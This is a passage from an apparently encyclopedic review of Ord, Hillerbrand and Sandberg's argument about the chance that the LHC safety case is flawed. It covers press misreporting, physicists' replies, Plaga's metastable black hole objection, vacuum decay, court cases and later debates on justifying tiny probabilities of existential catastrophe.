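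A limit of 1,000 deaths is generous, given Kent's view that no government would license an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The 1-in-10,000 failure rate is harder to judge, because the black hole case has several layers. Suppose it consists of three arguments, each with a 1% chance of failing, and the danger is real only if all three fail. If the failures are independent, the combined chance is 10⁻⁶, and the residual risk can be as high as 15%. If each later argument has a 10% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the combined chance is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴, and the limit on the residual risk returns to 0.15%.

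| How the three failures are related | Chance that all fail | Highest acceptable residual risk, 1,000 expected deaths | Highest acceptable residual risk, 1 expected death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 6.5 | 1 in 6,500 |
| 10% chance of each later failure | 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 650 | 1 in 650,000 |
| All fail together | 10⁻² | 1 in 65,000 | 1 in 65 million |

The actual arguments are at least partly independent. The white dwarf argument relies on astronomy and the long-range pull of gravity, and uses little of the quantum theory behind the first two arguments. The argument from charge may be stronger if the first one fails, since whatever stops a black hole from evaporating would probably also stop it from losing its charge. But the same two physicists developed all three arguments using the same general picture of extra dimensions. Something between the first two rows seems reasonable,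 but that is a guess.

Ord and colleagues could not find plausible numbers that met their inequality without "significant argument" to support them. The first row meets it easily at 1,000 deaths, but someone would have to show that the failures are independent, which is the kind of work they were asking for. They concluded that the safety report "should not be the final word" on the LHC and that an interdisciplinary group should estimate the missing quantities. They expected CERN to go ahead without those estimates.

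### What the press reported

Some accounts went further than the paper. Ronald Bailey, *Reason* magazine's science correspondent, covered Ord's July 2008 talk in "A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung" and reported that Ord had concluded CERN should not switch the machine on. Ord objected to the headline because it presented the chance that a theory was flawed as the chance of doomsday. In a correction, the magazine gave his own estimate of the risk as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000.

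That range was Ord's personal view and is not in the paper. It implies between 6,500 and 650,000 expected deaths, well above the 1,000 in the paper's illustration. Neither Ord nor the magazine explained how he arrived at the range.

Kurzweil Library's *How do we know the LHC really is safe?* (2009), a digest of a *New Scientist* article, introduced a different error. It described the Oxford group as questioning an estimate of "around 10^9 per year", presumably meaning 10⁻⁹. The one in a billion in "Probing the Improbable" was a made-up example, but the digest makes it look like a risk that physicists had calculated for the LHC and that Ord and colleagues had revised.

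### Replies from physicists and others

Mangano was in the audience for Ord's talk and replied angrily. According to Reason, he objected that the same 1-in-1,000 figure would fit anything. Ord answered that the method was only for experiments that might threaten humanity's survival. Bailey asked for another example, and Ord could not think of one. Mangano's objection is essentially the pencil objection, and it does not show that the chance of a flaw in CERN's argument is small.

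Bailey rejected Ord's argument because cosmic rays have produced trillions of similar collisions without disaster. This is strong evidence that the collider is safe, but it is also the main premise of the safety case, so it cannot establish how likely that case is to be wrong.

Much of the rest of the debate did not address Ord's argument. In *Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge 2010), CERN's representatives were answering a legal critique. James Gillies, the laboratory's head of communications, pointed out that the safety group's report had been peer reviewed and that a committee of outside scientists had endorsed it. John Ellis, a member of the safety group, said that new worries about accelerators always came back to the cosmic ray argument. He called the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion", though he accepted that the public had a right to see CERN make its case.

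Ellis may have been right about the physics, but a reviewer who regards the answer as settled is more likely to miss a mistake. Four of the group's five members worked at CERN. Kent told Cartlidge that independent experts should assess such experiments before anyone builds them.

Another reply predates the paper. In the summer of 2008, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson jokingly demanded in *Better safe than sorry* that CERN start the LHC immediately and keep it running until someone proved that it was safe to turn off. Aliens might enslave us, he wrote, if they arrived and found that we had not yet discovered the Higgs boson. He explained his serious point in the comments, which was that *not* running the LHC also has unknown consequences, and that critics were counting only the dangers of running it.

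The economist Robin Hanson objected that running the machine must carry a greater risk of immediate destruction than not running it. Aaronson agreed, but said he had no idea which choice made the end of civilisation by 2100 more likely. He imagined, for example, that the LHC might draw physicists away from other jobs, and that Iranian scientists would fill those jobs instead of working on their country's nuclear programme. He did not think this was likely, but he thought there were thousands of such stories. He expected the benefits of the LHC to outweigh the "infinitesimal" risk of a strangelet disaster, because scientific understanding has generally done good.

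This is a better reply than Mangano's because it compares the two choices. But it still assumes that the collider risk is infinitesimal, which Ord denied. If the risk were one in a million, the LHC would have to reduce the risk from other threats to humanity by about as much to offset it, and nobody has shown whether it does. Aaronson himself accepted that the case against the LHC would be strong if running it were known to be orders of magnitude more dangerous than leaving it off.

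### Plaga's objection

The physicist Rainer Plaga made the most detailed criticism of the black hole calculations in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008). Giddings and Mangano had considered black holes that evaporate at once and ones that never evaporate. Plaga proposed a third kind, which evaporates slowly at first and radiates more as it grows. In his example, it would reach about a kilogram inside the Earth and then stop growing, because its radiation would push matter away as fast as gravity pulled it in. It would keep releasing 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, equivalent to 12 megatons of TNT every second. The same object inside a white dwarf would be too faint to notice, so the survival of white dwarfs would not rule it out.

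Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, replied that a black hole of that size should emit about a tenth of a microwatt, less than Plaga's figure by a factor of 10²³. They thought he had used the ordinary relation between a black hole's mass and radius at a scale where it does not hold. Plaga answered that they had gone back to the standard theory of evaporation, which his scenario replaced with a model by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms. Giddings and Mangano seem to have the stronger argument, because a scenario that assumes weaker radiation than normal should not produce radiation 10²³ times stronger. Casadio and Harms also argued, in a 2009 paper with a colleague, that their model does not lead to catastrophic growth, but Plaga replied that they had left out part of the possible range of one parameter.

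Plaga's other, simpler objection was to Giddings and Mangano's assumption that every black hole has at least three times the Planck mass, the mass scale at which gravity becomes strong. They assumed this because the theory is unreliable below that mass, but Plaga pointed out that lighter black holes could still form and might pass through a white dwarf without stopping. Giddings and Mangano's reply did not address this objection. The assumption is a possible model failure in the white dwarf argument, but it would matter only if black holes also turned out to be both stable and neutral.

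### Black holes at higher energies

Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, repeated the analysis for a proposed collider of 100 TeV, about seven times the LHC's design energy. They could still rule out stable charged black holes. They could use white dwarfs to rule out neutral ones only if the Planck mass was below 7.3 TeV, but they calculated that the collider could make black holes even if the Planck mass was well above that. The safety argument for the LHC may therefore not cover a more powerful collider, though they said better data on cosmic rays might close this loophole.

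They also found that a simplification in the 2008 study made it underestimate how many black holes the Earth would trap. In their own case, the same simplification would have lowered the number to between 50% and 70% of the correct value. This error in the safety argument did not change its conclusion, because Giddings and Mangano had assumed that some black holes would be trapped anyway.

The LHC has found no black holes, but the usual searches would miss a stable neutral one, because they look for the burst of particles from a black hole that evaporates. Indirect limits are more useful. By 2016 LHC data had put the Planck mass above 3.5 TeV. Under Giddings and Mangano's rule, the lightest black hole would then be 10.5 TeV, which is still within the LHC's range. Sokolov and Pshirkov used a minimum of five times the Planck mass, which gives 17.5 TeV, beyond the LHC's range.

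### A new mechanism: black holes and vacuum decay

After 2008, physicists proposed that a tiny black hole might trigger vacuum decay, a danger the safety group had not considered. *Higgs boson cosmology* (2015) raised the "alarming prospect" of this at the LHC if extra dimensions exist. *Higgs Vacuum Decay from Particle Collisions?* (2018) examined the idea in more detail. *Higgs Vacuum Decay in a Braneworld* (2019) recalls an earlier calculation by the same group in which some small black holes triggered decay faster than they evaporated. In that case, rapid evaporation, the first defence in the 2008 safety case, would give no protection.

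The cosmic ray argument still applies to the risk that a microscopic black hole triggers vacuum decay. The black hole's speed doesn't matter, because one crossing the Earth at nearly the speed of light could trigger decay as well as one at rest. *Bounds on extra dimensions from micro black holes* (2018) therefore treats the vacuum's survival as evidence against some theories with extra dimensions. Any such inference is weakened by a selection effect, since nobody would survive decay to observe it, but Tegmark and Bostrom designed their argument from the age of the Earth for this problem.

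Later calculations cast doubt on the mechanism itself. *Black holes don't source fast Higgs vacuum decay* (2022) argues that earlier work left out how the black hole's heat affects the Higgs field, and that including it makes the decay negligibly slow. *Vacuum Decay around Black Holes formed from Collapse* (2025) finds only a weak effect, which disappears for the smallest black holes. But *Vacuum Decay and Baryogenesis Associated with Primordial Black Holes at Finite Temperature* (2026) still studies black holes as triggers of vacuum decay in the early universe.

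This episode partly supports Ord and colleagues. Experts had missed a possible mechanism, and one of their main arguments didn't apply to it. But a more general argument already applied, and the danger looked smaller as physicists studied it.

### The operating record

RHIC began colliding nuclei in 2000. The LHC first circulated beams in September 2008, broke down within days, and produced its first collisions in November 2009. It has run at 13.6 TeV, close to its design energy, since 2022. By December 2026 neither machine had caused any of the feared disasters.

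This record provides very little evidence about the risks in dispute. If the total risk from the LHC had been 1 in 10,000, the top of Ord's range, there would still have been a 99.99% chance of no disaster, almost the same as if the risk had been zero. The record is strong evidence only against the view that a disaster was likely.

The selection effect may weaken the evidence further. It is not obvious that people already alive in 2008 should ignore their survival altogether, but the record would be weak evidence even if they counted their survival in full.

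The record is weaker still for slow disasters. In the fastest cases that Sokolov and Pshirkov considered, a stable black hole would need at least 100,000 years to consume the Earth, so nobody would know yet if the LHC had made one in 2010.

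## Later uses and criticisms of the argument

### How small a probability can anyone justify?

Yudkowsky, whose lottery example the 2008 paper borrows, had already described a related problem in his own beliefs in a blog post, "Horrible LHC Inconsistency", which MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Horrible LHC Inconsistency*, dates to 22 September 2008, two months after Ord's talk and shortly before the preprint. Yudkowsky would much rather have run the collider than press a button with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world, so he must have thought the collider's risk was lower than that. Yet he did not believe he could make a million statements as well supported as the claim that the LHC was safe and be wrong only about once.

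In January 2010 a member of the forum LessWrong, writing as komponisto, replied in *Advancing Certainty* that people there feared overconfidence so much that they overcorrected. Komponisto thought the image of the million statements was misleading, because making them at a rate of one every ten seconds would take months and anyone would slip up from exhaustion. Komponisto suggested imagining a computer that holds a model of the world and prints thousands of probabilities in a few seconds. In komponisto's view, a probability measures the strength of the evidence, so doubt about the model needs evidence too. Komponisto argued that Lord Kelvin's mistakes, once physicists have understood them, are much weaker grounds for doubting a calculation made today.

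That last step is too quick, because the designers of Castle Bravo knew far more physics than Kelvin and still made a new mistake. One commenter added that in experiments, people who claim 99% certainty are wrong about 40% of the time. This is a good point, but so is the reply to it, which used the example of a marble statue. If a physicist calculates that the statue has practically no chance of waving its arm, surveys of human overconfidence clearly shouldn't raise that chance to 1 in 100. A general record of human error therefore isn't enough to determine how far to move any particular estimate.

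Another commenter applied the same reasoning as Ord and colleagues to a lottery, without mentioning their paper. The commenter put the probability that a calculation of the lottery's value is right at between 90% and 99.9%. If the calculation is wrong, the probability that a ticket is a good buy might be between 1 in 10 billion and 1 in 10,000. Doubt about the arithmetic would justify always playing only if the second probability were close to 1. According to the commenter, the mistake is to treat a wrong calculation as evidence for the opposite answer.

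Scott Alexander made the best-known version of the case for caution in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (December 2010). His example is a model built from polls that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning an election about which nothing else is known. Alexander would be much less confident than the model, because political scientists get confused, programs have bugs, and staff publish numbers next to the wrong candidate more often than once in a billion times. Errors could also make the model too cautious, but without the model Alexander would give each candidate a 50% chance, so any weakness in it should move him back towards 50%. If there is a 1% chance that the model is worthless, the incumbent's chance of losing is about 0.5%, or five million times the model's figure.

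This is the argument of "Probing the Improbable" in different words, though Alexander does not cite the paper. A reader recommended it in the comments. Alexander also applies the point to the LHC, where some LessWrong users had cited cosmic rays and put the chance of disaster at around 1 in 10²² or 1 in 10²⁵. He replied that someone who is 99% sure an argument is sound can use it to lower a probability by a factor of a hundred at most. The simple cosmic ray argument did have a gap, and Giddings and Mangano had needed evidence from white dwarfs to fill it.

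The argument cannot rule out all tiny probabilities, as lotteries show. If a billion people each hold one ticket and there is one prize, their chances must add up to 1. If every holder insisted on a chance of at least one in a million, the total would be at least 1,000. Bob's chance is one in a billion before anyone builds a model, and the possibility of a rigged draw does not change that. Alexander adds an exception: the organisers might declare everyone a winner and split the jackpot a billion ways. If that counts as winning, it is probably likelier than one in a billion and accounts for most of Bob's chance.

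The election and the lottery are easier cases than the collider because each has a clear probability to fall back on if the model fails (50% for the election, one in a billion for the lottery). Nobody has a comparable figure for whether a new machine will destroy the Earth. If it is one in a million, a safety argument that is 99% reliable can reduce the risk to about 1 in 100 million, well below the level that troubled Yudkowsky. If it is one in a hundred, the same argument leaves a risk of 1 in 10,000. Alexander's rule limits how much an argument can change a probability, but it doesn't provide a value for P(X|not-A), the probability of disaster if the argument is wrong.

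### A judge who cannot check the physics

The most detailed practical use of the paper was by a lawyer, Johnson (2009), who asked in *The Black Hole Case* what a court should do if a lawsuit to stop the LHC reached the question of safety. No case had done so. A Swiss court dismissed one suit because CERN has immunity under its treaty with Switzerland. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request in a short email that gave no reasons. In Hawaii, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner (whose letter to *Scientific American* had set off the Brookhaven scare) sued under an American environmental law. The judge, Helen Gillmor, wrote that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists", but ruled that American involvement in the project was too slight to give her jurisdiction. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010.

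Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected another complaint that year. It held that general distrust of the laws of physics was not enough, and that a complainant had to explain how the alleged harm might come about, even if that harm was the destruction of the Earth. In the terms of the 2008 paper, the court would not act on P(not-A) alone and wanted some reason to think that P(X|not-A) was not negligible.

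Johnson thought courts had the power to intervene. In 1946 an American appeals court found for a railway that wanted to stop coal mining under a mountainside, although a landslide was unlikely to hit a train. "A court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds," the judges wrote. The difficulty is that the usual legal tests don't work on a case like this:

- A judge can grant a temporary injunction if the case raises "serious questions" and the balance of hardship tips sharply towards the plaintiff. The loss of the Earth outweighs any delay to an experiment, so everything depends on whether the questions are serious, and a judge may have ten days to learn enough particle physics to decide.
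- American courts screen expert evidence partly by whether a theory is testable and generally accepted. The test here is the experiment itself, and the physicists whose acceptance counts are the people the plaintiffs are suing or their colleagues.
- Cost-benefit analysis gives whatever answer the inputs dictate. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner had valued human extinction at $600 trillion, or $500 trillion after discounting, and assumed a one-in-a-million risk over RHIC's ten years. He found a net loss of $100 million. Johnson lowered the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, raised the yearly benefit of the research from $250 million to $350 million, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion.

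Johnson therefore proposed that judges examine the people and the process behind a safety claim. Under his four-part test, a court would ask how new and unsettled the underlying theory is, and how likely the scientists are to have made ordinary mistakes in data, assumptions or calculation. It would also ask whether the group's culture discourages doubt, and whether anyone vouching for safety has something to gain. A judge can investigate all of this by questioning witnesses and reading internal documents.

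Johnson takes most of his discussion of ordinary mistakes from "Probing the Improbable". He quotes its central claim, gives its formula in a footnote, and repeats what it says about retraction rates, dosing errors and Castle Bravo. He then looks for weak points in CERN's case himself. He points out, for example, that five of the eight white dwarfs Giddings and Mangano relied on came from a single 2007 paper by astronomers who did not know that anyone would use their measurements to judge a collider's safety.

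Johnson's history of the safety case is also uncomfortable for CERN. In 1999 physicists said that no foreseeable collider could make black holes. In 2001 theorists showed that the LHC might. A 2003 safety report answered that the black holes would evaporate, but in 2004 William Unruh, a pioneer of black hole theory, questioned the reasoning behind evaporation. CERN then commissioned new arguments. Johnson reads this as a sign that the theory was changing too fast to support firm assurances. That is a fair point about P(not-A), the probability that a safety argument is unsound, although critics should also want physicists to repair their arguments in response to criticism.

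A footnote in Johnson's *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes a good example of an undetected error. The error was in a paper by Kent about careless risk figures, which gave 1 in 5,000 for one of the Brookhaven bounds. Johnson quoted the number in his 2009 article but could not derive it when he later tried. He wrote to Kent, who corrected it to 1 in 10,000 in 2015, eleven years after publication. The mistake was only a factor of two and changed nobody's conclusion.

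The 2016 article is mainly about American government laboratories, which largely decide for themselves whether their experiments are safe. Sovereign immunity blocks most suits against them, and the law on reviewing agency decisions was written with regulators in mind. Johnson pointed out that American regulators often step in when a private product has a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. Meanwhile Brookhaven had extended RHIC's programme and started colliding copper and uranium nuclei without a new safety assessment.

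In a third work on the collider, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Johnson (2017) pushed the 2008 argument too far. He took two of the error rates from "Probing the Improbable", 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, as a rough guide to the chance that CERN's assessment was wrong, and wrote that this chance must account for most of the "total ceiling" on the LHC's risk. The ceiling is correct, because P(X|not-A) cannot be more than 1, but a ceiling of 1% or 10% would apply equally to almost any experiment with a published safety argument, including many that nobody worries about. Johnson does say that a flawed assessment would not make the LHC dangerous, but he has no way to lower the ceiling.

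The chapter also describes how CERN avoided giving a number of its own. In 2007 its chief scientific officer, Jos Engelen, told *The New Yorker* that officials had instructions to say the probability of disaster was zero, not very small. Mangano did give a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in his talk at the Oxford conference in 2008, but that was the chance of a particular white dwarf surviving if dangerous black holes were possible. It measures how strong the evidence would be if the white dwarf argument were sound, not the chance that the LHC is dangerous.

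Johnson's revised test keeps the questions about culture and self-interest and adds one about whether the scientists apply the same standards outside their own field. His example is the physicist Lisa Randall, who wrote that the risk from LHC black holes was "essentially nonexistent". In the same book she warned that financial experts had ignored unlikely events, and that any risk assessment is hard to adjust for the chance that its own assumptions are wrong. Randall admitted she did not quite know how to resolve the tension.

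This is a sensible way to decide how far to trust a witness, but a court would still need separate evidence about the residual risk.

### Existential risk research

The argument soon entered the literature on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Nick Bostrom, who directed the institute where Ord and colleagues worked, cites them in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) and reproduces their diagram. He repeats their argument and formula, suggests that P(X|not-A) may be fairly high, and presents this as a general lesson about new technologies and poorly understood natural phenomena. Like Ord and colleagues, he gives no method for telling when the residual risk is high, which is the weakest part of the 2008 paper.

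In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord returns to Castle Bravo and compares the calculation behind it with another from the early nuclear programme, on whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicists got the atmosphere calculation right but the Castle Bravo one wrong. Ord thinks this record was too unreliable to stake humanity's future on, though he does not conclude that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was 50%.

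The book also gives Ord's own estimates of risk over the next hundred years, which the 2008 argument affects very unevenly. He puts the risk of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. If his reasoning has a 1% chance of being worthless, the corrected figure is between 3.3% and 4.3%, well within the factor of three that he allows for error. His figure for exploding stars is one in a billion. With the same 1% chance of failure, that estimate holds only if the risk in the case where his reasoning is worthless is no more than about 1 in 10 million. Our species has survived natural hazards for about 2,000 centuries, which suggests that the risk from them is not much above 1 in 1,000 per century, even if all the astronomy is wrong. This independent evidence is useful but much too weak to support a figure of one in a billion, and a new machine has no such record.

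In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (2020), Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed how researchers arrive at such numbers. They compared methods such as surveys of experts, extrapolation from smaller events and models that break a disaster into steps. They judged the methods partly on rigour and on how well they handle uncertainty, and found no single best one. This matters for the 2008 argument because researchers must use one of these methods to estimate P(X|not-A), and each can fail in its own way.

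Peter Hatfield's *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022) addresses a similar problem in ordinary science. Researchers usually report a measurement with an error range that covers only the errors they have thought of. Hatfield compared two methods that allow for large unidentified effects by thickening the tails of the probability distribution, and tried them on a series of case studies.

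Thicker tails can make large errors much more likely. On the usual bell curve, a measurement has about a 1 in 1.7 million chance of being more than five standard deviations from the truth. If there is a 1% chance that an unnoticed problem makes the real uncertainty ten times larger, the chance of so large an error rises to about 0.6%, more than 10,000 times higher. This calculation applies the 2008 formula to a measurement. Physicists can often check the correction by measuring the same quantity again in a different way, which is impossible for the end of the world.

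### Thorstad and Chappell on "nontrivial" probabilities

The philosophers David Thorstad and Richard Chappell disagree about what to do when such checks are impossible. Thorstad criticises writers on existential risk for giving a catastrophe a "nontrivial" probability without new evidence. Even a 1% probability can determine the conclusion when the whole human future is at stake. Chappell replies that no single model should settle a question with such high stakes. Someone who relies on one reassuring model must be extremely confident in it to ignore what other models imply.

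In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad models a world where the risk of extinction, *r*, is the same in every century and each century that humanity survives is worth *v*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk adds only *fv*, so even removing all of it is worth no more than one extra century. This is because, in a dangerous world, humanity would probably not last long even if it survived this century.

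Removing this century's risk is worth far more if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 10%, and that humanity will last another million centuries if it survives this one. Removing the risk is then worth about 100,000*v*. Someone who gives this second model only a 1% chance of being right still gets an expected value of 1,000*v* from it, a thousand times the maximum under the first model. On Chappell's principle, that person should not decide by the first model alone. Thorstad objects that this result depends almost entirely on the 1%, which has to be justified.

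The same disagreement arises over P(X|not-A) for the collider. If a safety argument fails, the residual risk is an average over whatever might be true instead, weighted by how likely each possibility is:

P(X|not-A) = Σ P(Mᵢ|not-A) × P(X|Mᵢ, not-A),

where each Mᵢ is a different account of the physics. Chappell's approach favours giving some weight to the dangerous accounts. If one of them gets a weight of 1% and implies a 10% chance of disaster, the residual risk is at least 1 in 1,000, the value that Ord and colleagues used in their worked example. On Thorstad's approach, finding a hole in a safety argument is not evidence for any particular disaster. The dangerous account should keep whatever weight the remaining evidence gives it, which might be one in a billion.

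Thorstad is more convincing where the 1% is chosen only because it sounds modest. There are endless ways to describe a disaster, and they cannot all have a 1% chance of being true. But a probability of one in a billion is also a very confident claim about physics. Anyone who makes it needs arguments that would hold even if the first one failed, and those arguments can also be flawed.
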